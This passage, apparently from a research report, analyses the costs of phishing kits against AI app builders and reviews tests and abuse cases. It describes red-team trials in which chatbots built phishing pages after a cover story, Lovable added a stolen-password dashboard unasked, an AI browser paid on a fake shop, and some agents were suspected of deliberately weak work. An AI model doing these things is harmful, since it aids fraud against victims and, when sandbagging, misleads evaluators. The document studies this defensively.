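That assumption overstated the builders' cost advantage, at least for anyone producing fake subscription sites in bulk. It holds up better for a fraudster who wants a single site, because they would spend the full $251 on one page, and a free builder account is far cheaper.

### Kits that rob their users

Some phishing kits have long copied stolen data in secret, which makes them worth less to their users. For *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna collected kits for two months from April 2008. They installed each kit on an isolated server, had a browser fill in its forms with plausible data, and intercepted every email it tried to send. They counted a kit as having a backdoor if it also tried to send the data to an address hidden in its code.

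Cova and colleagues found that 129 of the 353 working kits (37%) they had downloaded from sites that gave kits away sent the stolen data to a hidden recipient. So did 61 of the 150 kits (41%) taken from live phishing sites. Twenty of those live kits used addresses that also turned up in the giveaway kits, so phishers were evidently deploying free kits without noticing the hidden recipient. The researchers conclude that people who write free kits let others do the risky and laborious work of putting up sites and attracting victims, and then collect the stolen data.

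The closest recent evidence uses a different measure, the share of kits that contain a web shell, which is a script that lets anyone who knows about it run commands on the server. Lim and colleagues found web shells in 1,668 of their 13,344 kits (12.5%). One of these shells appeared in 204 phishing campaigns. Whoever controls the shell can take the data the phisher has just stolen, which the researchers call a theft chain. But some of the shells may belong to the phishers themselves, who need a way to control servers they have hijacked. The drop from about 40% to 12.5% therefore doesn't show that kit authors have become more honest.

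As a rough calculation, suppose that 40% of free kits still leak and that a leak halves what the phisher earns from each login, so average earnings per login fall by a fifth. Switching from a free kit to a builder would then shorten the break-even lifetime by 27% when delivery costs $50, compared with 8% without leaks. When delivery costs $5, it would shorten it by 47%, compared with 33%. At the higher delivery cost, avoiding leaks would be worth more than saving the half hour of labour.

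Phishers may not switch tools to avoid a hidden recipient in a kit's code. Those who can read the code can delete the recipient, and those who can't usually don't know it is there.

### Sellers, suppliers and hired hands

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) looks at a dozen phishing services in the Chinese-language underground. Besides phishing pages, their developers typically offer personal data, domain registration, servers, bulk messaging, money laundering and devices that intercept phone signals, and some trade in stolen cards. YY Lai Yu, first advertised in August 2024, lets customers register domains from its control panel. Customers of such services can buy the page, its delivery and help with cashing out in one place, which an AI app builder can't match.

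YY Lai Yu also covers more than the biggest brands. Since November 2025 it has offered more than 400 templates, with a heavy focus on Japan. Besides Amazon and Apple, they include a Japanese railway, regional payment apps, securities firms and parcel carriers. Its operators wrote lures about expiring loyalty points and a winter electricity subsidy. Kits may still not cover small employers and local banks, but only fairly obscure brands have no template for sale.

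Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, has the best figures on labour. *Illicit Enterprise* (Taisiia G., 2026), an article by one of its analysts, counts 197 phishing-related offers from 170 account names. Most accounts posted only one or two. Recruitment was the largest category, at 31%. Of the recruitment offers, 57.4% sought traffic providers, who bring visitors to phishing pages, 11.5% sought coders, and 9.8% sought callers, who manipulate victims by phone after they click. Intel 471's *2026 Phishing Outlook*, the study behind the article, covers the same three roles.

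These percentages correspond to about 61 recruitment offers, of which 35 were for traffic, seven for coders and six for callers. Seven advertisements are too few to support a strong conclusion, but recruiters on these forums sought traffic five times as often as coders, as one would expect if phishing pages were already cheap and getting visitors to them were not. Recruiters pay a share of the profit, a monthly retainer or a fixed price per task, and often require a reputation or a deposit.

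The *2026 Phishing Outlook* also lists Telegram bots that build phishing pages among the tools that enable phishing. Criminals could therefore get a page on request without using Lovable or v0.

A few suppliers can still carry much of the volume, even though the 170 accounts suggest a market of many small sellers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages*, describes YAM Store, a marketplace that sold phishing kits alongside stolen cloud accounts. Ahmed (2026), in *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains*, reports that YAM Store and two linked services, CoGUI and Iron Man, had enabled over a billion malicious messages since January 2026. ITPro's *Phishing kits soared in popularity last year* cites the security company Barracuda's figures that rented kits were behind 90% of high-volume campaigns in 2025 and that the number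 of known kits doubled in a year.

Flare's *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets* draws on the largest set of advertisements. Flare's keyword search of a year of underground posts returned 8,627 items, of which it classed 3,130, just over a third, as real threats. Flare counted about 44% as concerning kits for several brands at once, and most of those bundles covered banks, online shops and PayPal. English accounted for about 77% of the material and Russian for about 5%, though Flare admits that its search method may have skewed the languages. Flare, Intel 471 and ZeroFox all sell monitoring of these markets, so they gain when the trade looks large and growing. That is a reason to distrust words like "industrial" more than the counts.

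### Sellers who add AI themselves

Phishing kits have improved alongside AI app builders. Netcraft, a company that detects phishing, reported in 2025 that the sellers of darcula, a Chinese-language phishing service, had added generative AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2026 that darcula had moved away from fixed templates altogether. A customer supplies the address of a genuine website, and the service copies its look and code. Part of this is ordinary automation that needs no language model. This copying removes the main weakness of kits in the cost model, which was that templates didn't cover every brand. Darcula customers also get a control panel and live capture of one-time codes, and they don't have to persuade a commercial company's AI to imitate a bank.

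Other sellers advertise similar features. *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (Malwarebytes, 2026) covers BlueKit, which helps its users with fake login pages and scam messages. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026) applies the same "AI-powered" label to Outsider Enterprise, which stole card details and passwords. The label helps criminals sell their products and security companies attract attention, so on its own it is weak evidence of how much work the AI does.

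EvilTokens' selling point is that it uses AI to write a lure for each victim. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, and linked much of it to subscription services. SC Media credits EvilTokens with the 1,380% rise, but the figure covers the whole category. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to approve it by typing a code into the real login page. The attacker doesn't need a copy of that page, so a tool that makes copies cheaper is of little use.

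Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 its researchers have seen more underground offers to hire people who can use AI on someone else's behalf, including prompt engineers. This fits badly with the idea that AI has made specialists unnecessary, because there would be little reason to pay someone to write a request if a written request were enough. Perhaps some criminals don't know how easy the tools have become, or perhaps they are paying for skill in getting a commercial model to produce what they want.

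### What an advertisement leaves out

The prices in the table are asking prices. Sellers may give regular customers discounts, take a share of the profit, or never find a buyer. The advertisements don't include sales figures, and each kit counts as one listing however many people use it, so the prices can't show what phishers typically pay.

Some offers are fraudulent. In 2026, ZeroFox judged that there was a roughly even chance that one seller's tiered phishing tools were genuine, despite the technical detail in the advertisements. If half of such offers are fake and buyers can't tell which, a real $350 service costs $700 on average to obtain. Reputation, deposits and short trial periods lower that cost, which may partly explain why Tycoon sold ten-day access. A commercial app builder delivers the product at the listed price, and a newcomer with no contacts on the forums might value that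 reliability more than the difference in price.

ZeroFox also made the reasonable guess that the high price of that seller's most advanced tool would deter individuals, making criminal groups the more likely buyers.

The largest gap in the evidence is buyers' profits. Ousat and colleagues report that they could not follow what happened to the data. Nobody has matched the price of a kit with the money its buyers made, so it is impossible to say whether $350 is a lot for Tycoon's customers. Advertised prices do give an upper limit on the cost of the page, because sellers asking much more than most phishers would pay would have lost their customers to the free and nearly free alternatives.

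### How much was left to save

Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* quotes researchers who say that what once took a developer, a template kit and time now often takes a prompt and a few iterations. Their example was a site for an invented browser extension, and they are probably right about sites like that. But criminals could copy login pages without a developer long before then.

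Hosting was less of an obstacle than it may seem, even before AI app builders had many users. Lim and colleagues found that 38.4% of the 906,731 phishing websites in their final data set, whose collection ended in January 2024, used a publishing service such as Wix or Blogger, which provides hosting and a free subdomain. Blogger alone seems to have hosted about 220,000 of them. An AI app builder with its own database and server functions does offer something new on a free address, because Wix and Blogger didn't readily give phishers control over the server.

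An AI app builder could save a phisher almost no money on a copied page of a popular brand, because the kit cost between nothing and about $100. It could save perhaps half an hour of labour per site, the trouble of finding a kit that works (Ji and colleagues found that many don't), and the losses from kits that leak. In the cost model, these savings equal 8% to 47% of the break-even lifetime, and the upper end requires both cheap delivery and a leaking kit.

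For accounts with a second-factor check, the builder does not replace anything the $120 or $350 paid for. A builder is most useful to someone who wants a few custom sites, has no programming skills or forum contacts, and would otherwise have had to buy a $249 toolkit or a darcula subscription, or spend several days on the work.

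## Controlled tests of AI-generated phishing pages

The cost model includes half an hour to make a phishing page with an AI app builder, assuming the tool produces something usable within a few tries. Some researchers have tested this by having language models generate pages in bulk and checking whether the pages worked. Others signed up for the builders and tried to make a phishing site themselves.

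The bulk tests grew out of smaller experiments. In 2023 Begou and colleagues got ChatGPT to write the main parts of a phishing site, including a copy of the target's page and the code that collects what visitors type. Roy and colleagues tested a wider range of commercial chatbots in 2024. According to Ji and colleagues, they found that anti-phishing tools did no better against the generated sites than against hand-made ones. Roy's team checked that the requested parts, such as a login form, were present, but didn't run the sites to see whether they captured anything. Three of the team's own members judged how the pages looked.

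### Fourteen models, four brands

PhishGen, the 2026 study by Ji and colleagues, is the most thorough of these tests. The researchers picked Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, one brand from each of the four kinds of business that phishers imitate most. They used 14 models, of which four are commercial (GPT 5, GPT 4.1, Gemini and Llama 4), six are small open models that anyone can download, and four are "uncensored" models, which are open models altered to rarely refuse a request. "GPT 5" here means GPT-5.1, and "Gemini" is a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

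Each model that accepts images received 518 requests per brand, and each text-only model received 296. The requests varied in wording and came with a written description, a screenshot of the real login page or the page's code. The uncensored models also received a second set that openly asked for a phishing site. The total was 30,192 attempts.

The models answered 29,217 of these requests, and 28,121 of the answers displayed as proper web pages, which the researchers call valid. An automated browser then submitted made-up login details on each valid page. A page counted as working only if those details were saved to a file on the server. By this test, 10,889 pages worked, or 38.7% of the valid pages and 36.1% of all attempts.

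These figures include some human help. During generation the researchers found 9,383 samples with faults such as missing brand elements or a wrong layout, so they tightened the requests and generated those pages again. A determined fraudster would do the same, but nobody recorded how long this took. The researchers never edited the code by hand, so the results apply to an attacker who can't program.

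### An average of very different models

| Source of the pages | Valid pages | Working pages | Share working | Mean similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 1,975 | 1,771 | 89.7% | 3.05 |
| Llama 4 | 2,037 | 1,611 | 79.1% | About 2.4 |
| Gemini | 2,051 | 1,455 | 70.9% | 2.94 |
| GPT 5 | 1,682 | 565 | 33.6% | 2.20 |
| Six open models | 11,638 | 3,353 | 28.8% | 1.84 |
| Four uncensored models | 8,738 | 2,134 | 24.4% | 1.66 |
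| Real phishing kits | 64 | 37 | 57.8% | Not rated |

The 38.7% average is a poor estimate for any particular tool. The four commercial models together produced working pages 69.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the other ten. Commercial app builders presumably run on strong models, so the commercial models' results are a better guide to them.

The uncensored models came last even though they refused almost nothing. Ji and colleagues conclude that practical risk depends on a model's ability as well as its willingness. That seems right, but all four uncensored models are small, so the test can't show how well a large uncensored model would do.

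### Do the best models beat the kits?

Ji and colleagues report that three models did better than real phishing kits. From a collection of 4,409 kits, they selected 64 that imitate the same four brands. Of these, 37 worked and 14 didn't, and they could not check the other 13 because the address for the stolen data was still an empty placeholder.

The 57.8% figure treats those 13 kits as failures. Buyers fill in the address before using a kit, so it seems fairer to exclude the 13. That leaves 37 of 51 kits working, or 73%, slightly above Gemini's 70.9%. If all 13 would have worked, the kit rate would be 78%, just under Llama 4's 79.1%. Only GPT 4.1 is clearly ahead under all three calculations. With 51 kits, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so Gemini and Llama 4 are roughly level with the kits.

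The researchers also tested the generated pages and the kits differently. A generated page passed if it saved the data to a file on the test machine. For the kits, they checked where each kit sends stolen data, such as an attacker's email account. A generated page that passed might still need more work before its owner could collect data remotely. The kits were also far bigger, averaging 28,551 tokens of page code (tokens are the short chunks in which models process text), against 199 to 811 for the models. Some of the kits' code is old or deliberately scrambled, but a page of a few hundred tokens is simple.

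Ji and colleagues avoided obscure brands because a bad result might only show that the company's site was missing from the model's training data. This makes sense for comparing models, but it leaves out local banks and small employers, where AI app builders have the largest advantage under the cost model.

### Pages that never save the data

Of the 17,232 valid pages that failed, 7,061 (41%) appeared to accept the visitor's form submission but stored nothing. Usually the code never wrote the data to a file or lacked permission to do so. A fraudster who can't read code might not notice until a whole campaign had brought in nothing, which in the cost model means paying S for no revenue.

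Other pages failed more visibly. Of these, 4,028 did not respond when the form was submitted, 1,859 had no form, and 1,931 had server code that crashed.

GPT 5's failures look different. It refused about a fifth of requests outright. In 347 of its 1,117 failures, the page redirected the visitor without saving anything. Brand names appeared on 3% to 23% of its pages, depending on the brand, compared with 79% to 100% for GPT 4.1. Ji and colleagues don't claim a cause, but safety training seems a likelier explanation than weak coding.

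GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is the newest of the 14 models, and models have become much better at programming since then. It also did worst of the commercial models, far behind the older GPT 4.1. Newer models could probably build these pages more reliably, but whether they will depends on their makers.

An AI app builder should avoid most of the unsaved-data failures, because it supplies the database and its user can test the form before publishing. The models in PhishGen had to write the page and the server code together, without running either. PhishGen therefore probably understates how often a builder would produce a working page, although no one has measured a builder's success rate on a comparable scale.

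### Models that can run their own code

Coding agents, which are language models that can create files, run commands and respond to errors, are closer to app builders. Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested 40 of them in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, giving each agent five differently worded requests to copy one website, with a picture of it attached.

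Nine agents, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex, produced a site that ran on all five tries, and at least 16 never produced one. A site passed if it started without errors and showed a page. The researchers did not check whether it saved a password, so these results don't measure the most common failure in PhishGen.

Two agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, recognised the request as dangerous and refused. The others complied, though the researchers suspect that some advanced models may have done poor work on purpose.

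In PhishGen, 79.1% of Llama 4 Maverick's pages worked, but as a coding agent it didn't produce a running site in five attempts. The Llama models mostly explained how to write the code instead of creating the files. By contrast, GPT-5 made one of the closest copies in the agent study, while its successor, GPT-5.1, mostly produced generic login pages in PhishGen. The two studies used different requests and target sites, which could account for some of this. Still, the software around a model and the way someone asks clearly matter a great deal, which is a reason not to apply either study's percentages directly to Lovable or v0.

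### How closely the pages resemble the originals

Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. The participants saw a screenshot of a generated page beside the real one and rated the similarity from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (nearly identical). The mean rating was 2.02, or about "slightly similar". Pages from GPT 4.1 averaged 3.05 and those from Gemini 2.94, both about "moderately similar". Mean ratings were 2.35 to 2.54 when the request included a screenshot of the real page, and 1.35 to 2.07 when it didn't.

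It is hard to tell how reassuring the mean of 2.02 is. Victims compare a fake page with their memory of the real one, so they may miss differences that are obvious side by side. The participants also never rated the phishing kits, so it is unknown whether a typical kit would have scored 4.5 or 2.5.

Logos allow an indirect comparison of the kits and the generated pages. An image-recognition tool found the brand's logo on 42.2% of the kits and 18.2% of the generated pages. Kits usually include a copy of the real logo file, while the models tried to redraw it. Wells Fargo lowers both numbers, because the tool found its logo on none of the generated pages and none of the 19 Wells Fargo kits. The tool probably fails to recognise that logo, since a separate detector that also relies on logos matched nine of those kits to the brand. Without Wells Fargo, the shares are 60% for the kits and 24% for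 the generated pages.

Poor logos can help the attacker evade detection. Phishpedia, the logo-based detector, flagged 53.1% of the kits but only 15.5% of the generated pages. GPT 4.1 made the most convincing copies, and Phishpedia caught about 87% of those that imitated Amazon or Facebook. In the cost model, a less faithful page may have a longer lifetime L but a lower share r of visitors who fall for it. It is unclear how much longer the page would last, because blocklists also rely on other signals, such as user reports.

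Generated pages may also be easier to recognise because they look alike. In PhishGen, an average of 73% of the pages for a given model and brand fell into one group of near-identical screenshots. The figure was 76% to 98% for the commercial models and 20% for the kits. Pages that copy the same original will inevitably look somewhat alike, but the kits copied those originals too. The finding casts some doubt on the argument, repeated in Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites*, that attackers can quickly replace a page after a takedown because the AI makes a slightly different version each time. Ji and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for styling patterns that models share.

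### Cost per working page

Ji and colleagues report the average cost of one generated page, which ran from $0.002 for Gemini to $0.71 for GPT 5. Since some pages fail, a phisher needs the cost per working page:

Cost per working page = cost per page / share of pages that work

A working page costs about $0.003 with Gemini ($0.002 / 0.709) and about $2.11 with GPT 5 ($0.71 / 0.336). If GPT 5's refusals cost as much as its pages, its figure rises to $2.60. Dividing machine time in the same way gives about 31 seconds per working page for Gemini and a little over four and a half minutes for GPT 5.

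GPT 5's $0.71 fee is surprisingly high, since its pages were shorter on average than Gemini's, so it is less trustworthy than the Gemini figure. Malloy and Tegawende give costs for some of their agents, and these are also small. The totals range from $0.024 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which produced a running site four times in five, to $1.70 for Qwen Coder-Plus, which did so every time. Their figures exclude the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which they used through a free educational account.

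App builders cost more to use than the cheapest models. Judging by Lovable's examples, a landing page with a login would use 3.2 credits, which cost $0.80 at $25 for 100 credits. Even if only one page in three worked, each working page would cost about $2.40.

The fraudster's time costs more than generating the page. If requesting and testing a page takes five minutes, at the $10 an hour used earlier, a model with Gemini's success rate needs 1.4 tries on average, or $1.18 of labour, to produce a working page that cost a third of a cent to generate. Half an hour allows six tries. At the overall success rate of 38.7%, the chance that at least one of the six pages works is about 95% if each try is independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true chance is lower with a weak model. With a strong model, half an hour looks like more than enough time to get a working page,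 though getting a convincing one could take longer.

### Guardio's benchmark

The most quoted test of an app builder is *VibeScamming* (April 2025) by Guardio Labs, the research team of the security company Guardio. It compares Lovable with two general chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The team opened free accounts and posed as a novice who wanted to steal Microsoft logins by text message. They used the same script of requests with each product, with branches for whether the product complied or refused.

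In the first stage, the researchers asked for the whole scam at once. Later stages covered the page's likeness to the original, avoiding detection, hosting, collecting the data and writing the text messages. The researchers gave up to 380 points in total for compliance and for how useful the result would be to a scammer. They then converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means stronger resistance. According to iHLS's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities of Popular AI Tools in Phishing Scams*, Lovable scored 1.8, Claude 4.3 and ChatGPT 8.0. These scores correspond to about 312, 217 and 76 of the original points, respectively.

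In the opening stage, Lovable earned the full 50 points because it immediately made a convincing login page and put it online. ChatGPT and Claude got 25 points each because they refused at first but helped after the researchers offered a cover story. Lovable's first page could not store passwords, and Lovable declined to help with that part. When the researchers raised the subject again later, Lovable built the storage and, without being asked, a dashboard for viewing the stolen passwords.

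The ranking of the three products is believable, but the scores are not precise. Guardio tested one scenario with one brand and doesn't report repeated runs, even though the same model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Its own staff judged the quality of the results, and in the messaging stage they gave Lovable "20+ out of 20". Guardio did not show the pages to potential victims.

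The score also mixes a product's safeguards with its features. Lovable earned 19 of 20 points for hosting, against 11 for Claude and 4 for ChatGPT, largely because every Lovable page goes online automatically. A builder that hosts the pages it makes would score worse even if its safeguards matched a chatbot's. This is a flaw in a measure of resistance to misuse, but it makes the score more informative about cost.

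Guardio has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against phishing, and it later became Lovable's partner for scanning the sites that users create. The benchmark also predates the safeguards Lovable introduced in July 2025, so Lovable's score of 1.8 applies to an earlier version of the product. Guardio said it would add more products and scenarios, but no second scored round seems to have followed.

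In another Guardio trial, for *Scamlexity*, researchers used a single request to make a fake Walmart shop on Lovable, with product listings and a checkout. Guardio says it took ten seconds to set up. The researchers used the shop to test Comet, a web browser that an AI operates on the user's behalf. When told to buy an Apple Watch, Comet sometimes refused or asked the user to finish the purchase, and sometimes entered the saved address and card details itself. This was the only one of these trials that involved a shop, the kind of site where app builders should save the most work. It shows that a shop can be made quickly, but a real scammer would also need human customers and a way to charge their cards.

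### Security companies try the builders

Several other companies have tried to make phishing sites with the builders, using less formal methods than Guardio's. In 2025, Proofpoint's researchers made working phishing sites, including the backend, on Lovable with one or two requests. One trial imitated well-known business software and met no refusals or errors. Lovable also added its own deceptive wording to keep visitors engaged. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about a similar project, it answered that building such a site would break OpenAI's rules.

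Okta, a company that sells login software, tested v0 after finding that phishers had used it to copy the login page of one of its customers. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reports that Okta's researchers could reproduce what they had seen. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) describes a video in which the researchers copy Okta's own login page with one short request. The video shows that v0 can make such a page but not how often it fails, because a company has no reason to publish its failed attempts.

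A trial by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was less impressive. KnowBe4's *Threat Actors Are Increasingly Abusing Generative AI Tools for Phishing* (2025) quotes the team's account. The website builder required only a valid email address, and about 60 seconds later the researchers had a page that impersonated their own company. The page lacked the design elements a criminal would want for imitating a brand, since the builder was meant to give new businesses a quick web presence. Results for this kind of builder do not carry over to builders that copy a screenshot, or vice versa.

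Security professionals, who know what a phishing page needs, ran all of these trials in 2025. A novice might take longer, or might not notice that a page doesn't save what victims enter. None of the trials timed inexperienced people making the same page with a builder and with a kit, which would be the most direct way to check the half hour assumed in the cost model.

### From a working page to a profitable one

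The tests show that strong models can produce working login pages, that app builders have put them online within minutes, and that generating one costs between a fraction of a cent and a few dollars. Profit also depends on other factors, above all r, the share of visitors who submit usable data, which none of the tests measured.

A slightly lower r, the share of visitors who fall for a page, could cancel the savings from using a builder. In the cost model, switching from a free kit to a builder shortens the break-even lifetime by 8% when delivery costs $50 a site. If 5% of visitors fall for the kit's page, that advantage disappears once the builder's rate drops below about 4.6%. When delivery costs $5, the rate has to drop below 3.3%. The kits' better logos make a drop of that size plausible, but it can't be estimated because the participants in PhishGen never rated a kit. A fraudster who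 pays a lot for each visitor has good reason to prefer the more convincing page, even if it costs more to make.

The tests don't show what attackers would choose, either. The researchers assigned the tools, whereas a fraudster can pick a free kit, a rented service with session relay or an app builder, and may stay with whatever already works. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to how AI companies decide when a model has become too dangerous. They argue that many of the companies' thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to real-world evidence. They propose combining such tests with data on attackers and outcomes in a single probability model, and use phishing as their example.

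Okta's researchers could easily copy the phishing pages and knew that real attackers had made the originals, but according to Axios, they had no evidence at the time that the attackers' pages had captured any passwords.

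## Reported abuse of AI app builders

Security companies have published reports of real abuse since early 2025. Like Okta, they know far more about the pages than about the victims, but their reports show how fraudsters used the builders. In some cases the builder hosted a complete site that took the victim's data. In others it hosted only a gate page in front of a rented phishing service, or a page that offered malware for download. Some fraudsters used a builder only to host pages or documents they could have made elsewhere. Only a complete site replaces a phishing kit, so counting all these uses together exaggerates how much money the builders save fraudsters.

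### Complete phishing sites

The fake UPS site that Proofpoint found on Lovable in June 2025 is the best-documented complete phishing site. Nearly 3,500 messages led to it, some through a second Lovable page that redirected visitors. The site collected personal details, card numbers and SMS codes and posted them to a Telegram channel. Its maker had used a free account, so any Lovable user could copy the project, change the brand and Telegram details through Lovable's chat, and start a new campaign with free hosting. Lovable removed the site after Proofpoint reported it, but Proofpoint gives no count of the copies.

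Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit found in November 2025 that imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange and stored passwords and wallet recovery phrases in a database. An administrator's panel let the operator approve a victim's session. Google's analysts concluded that the kit was built with Lovable because its code contained a Lovable database component and loaded images from Lovable's servers. They link part of the activity to a criminal group that phishes by text message and phone, but they also saw some evidence that several unrelated groups were using COINBAIT as a service. If so, Lovable reduced the kit seller's development costs, but not necessarily the price its customers paid.

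The v0 pages that Okta reported in July 2025 copied the sign-in pages of several brands. According to De la Hoz, the fraudsters also kept the copied logos on Vercel's servers. An Okta vice president told Axios that the company had never seen criminals use generative AI to make the phishing site itself, not just the message leading to it. Over the weeks Okta spent investigating, its researchers saw new v0 sites aimed at other technology companies.

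Cofense's cases from May 2026 include emails from fake recruiters for Nike, Adidas, Ferrari and Louis Vuitton. The emails linked to a page for scheduling an interview, followed by a fake Facebook or Google login page. In the Adidas version, the victim first saw a copy of the company's careers page. DeHarty attributes both the scheduling and login pages to Vercel's AI tool.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported in May 2026 that the Israeli security company RedAccess had found Lovable-built sites posing as Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. RedAccess came across the phishing sites while looking for company apps that employees had left open to the public, and the article doesn't say how many there were. The search covered 380,000 public items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, but the article mentions phishing only on Lovable.

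In June 2026 Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 8,000 phishing emails in 30 days that linked to forms on EdgeOne Pages, a service from the Chinese company Tencent that builds and hosts web applications with AI. The emails were in English, Korean and Russian. The plain forms asked for a name, an email address and a password, and sent them to a separate server that the attackers ran.

Some pages didn't work. *Scammers leave AI fingerprints all over fake antivirus renewal page* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a case that Malwarebytes found in September 2026. The page told Belgian visitors that their Avast subscription had renewed for €129.99 and offered a cancellation form that asked for a name, an email address and a mobile number. A scammer could then phone the victim, pose as support staff and talk them into installing remote-access software. But the form sent nothing, and according to two notes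 in the code, written in polite French, someone still had to connect it. Malwarebytes thinks the page was half finished or a template for sale. A form that accepts data and loses it was also the most common fault in PhishGen.

Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* argues that complete sites like these are a better option than renting a kit, partly because a subscription to a service such as darcula leaves a payment trail that police can follow. The cost model omits the risk of arrest, so this is a fair addition. But using a commercial builder can also increase that risk, because the company keeps records of users' accounts and requests and has to answer court orders, while a kit seller on Telegram can disappear.

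### Gate pages in front of rented kits

In the largest campaign in any of these reports, Lovable hosted only pages with a maths CAPTCHA. Proofpoint saw hundreds of thousands of messages linking to these pages in February 2025, sent to more than 5,000 organisations. People who solved the CAPTCHA were sent to a fake Microsoft login page run on Tycoon. A smaller campaign in June 2025 worked the same way, with emails that appeared to come from the victim's own human resources department. Most of the fake bank sites Proofpoint saw also used Lovable only to redirect visitors.

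In September 2025, Trend Micro reported on fake CAPTCHA pages only, counting 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify. The pages first appeared in January. The campaigns increased sharply from February to April, subsided, and increased again in August.

Dedenok (2026), in *Bubble*, describes how phishers used the Bubble app builder to make small apps that forwarded visitors to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. In June 2025, nearly 10,000 emails led to a Lovable page that posed as the cryptocurrency lender Aave and sent visitors to another site that asked them to connect their wallets.

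In all these campaigns, the attacker still needed a phishing service or a second site to commit the theft. A gate page complements a phishing kit, and when one of two complements gets cheaper, people usually want more of the other. In the cost model, a free gate page lengthens the site's lifetime, L, without changing the rental fee. An extra 2.6 hours of lifetime would cancel the builder's price advantage over the rented service, so a builder could make a rented kit more attractive.

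Sellers of phishing kits seem to have noticed AI app builders. Dedenok thinks it highly likely that at least one phishing-as-a-service platform already offers the Bubble pages to its customers. Maundrill (2026) reports on Athena StealthRoute, a rented phishing service with its own "AI Studio", in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*. Netcraft, which has followed one large cryptocurrency campaign for several years, says the campaign now uses AI-made lure sites as the first stage of its existing routine.

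An AI app builder mainly gives attackers free hosting at an address that mail filters tend to trust. The AI itself contributes little to a gate page, which may consist of one button or one puzzle, and attackers can get such a page in other ways. Securelist's *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA* describes a campaign in which the fake CAPTCHA page was on a hacked website. The generated code does help in one way, according to Dedenok, because it is so tangled that automated scanners often take it for a working app.

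The builders play a small part in Tycoon's success, judging by its total volume. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) puts Tycoon's phishing at an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. If "hundreds of thousands" means half a million, the February campaign on Lovable was about 3% of that monthly average. The two companies' figures cover different periods and different mail, but Tycoon's customers evidently had many other ways to reach their victims.

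### Download pages and plain hosting

Some pages spread malware instead of collecting visitors' data. At the end of July 2025, Proofpoint found a German-language campaign that impersonated a software company. Its links led to a Lovable page that looked like a secure invoice download. The download button fetched malware from Dropbox that gave the attacker control of the visitor's computer. Later campaigns used the same method in English.

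Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026) describes a similar scheme between November 2025 and January 2026. Emails about overdue invoices or lawsuits led to fake document viewers on Vercel, where the supposed document was a genuine remote-access program that gave the attacker access to the victim's computer. Cloudflare gives no indication that the pages were made with v0. Phishing kits for stealing passwords were never much use for this kind of attack, so an app builder replaces a simple web page and some cheap hosting rather than a kit.

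In other cases, attackers used the AI service only to host or share material. Trend Micro reported in April 2026 that attackers had used Kuse, an AI-powered web application, to store and share a phishing document. Unit 42 found phishing pages hosted on AI writing assistants, with no clear sign that AI had helped make the pages. Each had a message about new documents and a button leading to a fake login page elsewhere. De la Hoz distinguishes the v0 copies from another set of phishing sites that attackers only hosted on Vercel, which targeted Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency users.

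| Case | Date | What the builder or host supplied | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Microsoft login behind a Lovable CAPTCHA | February 2025 | Gate page for Tycoon | Hundreds of thousands of messages, over 5,000 organisations |
| CAPTCHA pages on Vercel, Lovable and Netlify | January to August 2025 | Gate pages | 98 sites |
| Sign-in pages copied with v0 | Mid-2025 | Complete pages | Several brands |
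| Fake UPS site on Lovable | June 2025 | Complete site | Nearly 3,500 messages |
| Fake Aave page on Lovable | June 2025 | Gate page for a wallet theft site | Nearly 10,000 messages |
| False invoice page on Lovable | July 2025 | Download page | Not stated |
| COINBAIT, made with Lovable | November 2025 | Complete kit | Not stated |
| False document viewers on Vercel | November 2025 to January 2026 | Download pages | Not stated |
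| Bubble apps | March 2026 | Gate pages | Not stated |
| Fake recruiters on Vercel | May 2026 | Complete sites | At least four brands |
| Brand copies on Lovable | May 2026 | Complete sites | At least four brands |
| Forms on EdgeOne Pages | June 2026 | Page and hosting | Over 8,000 messages in 30 days |

The two complete-site campaigns with a known size totaled about 11,500 messages. The February 2025 campaign, which used Lovable only as a gate, was at least 17 times that size. These are only a few campaigns, and larger ones may have gone unreported, but nothing published so far shows a complete site from an AI app builder operating at the volume of a rented service.

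### Which frauds gain most

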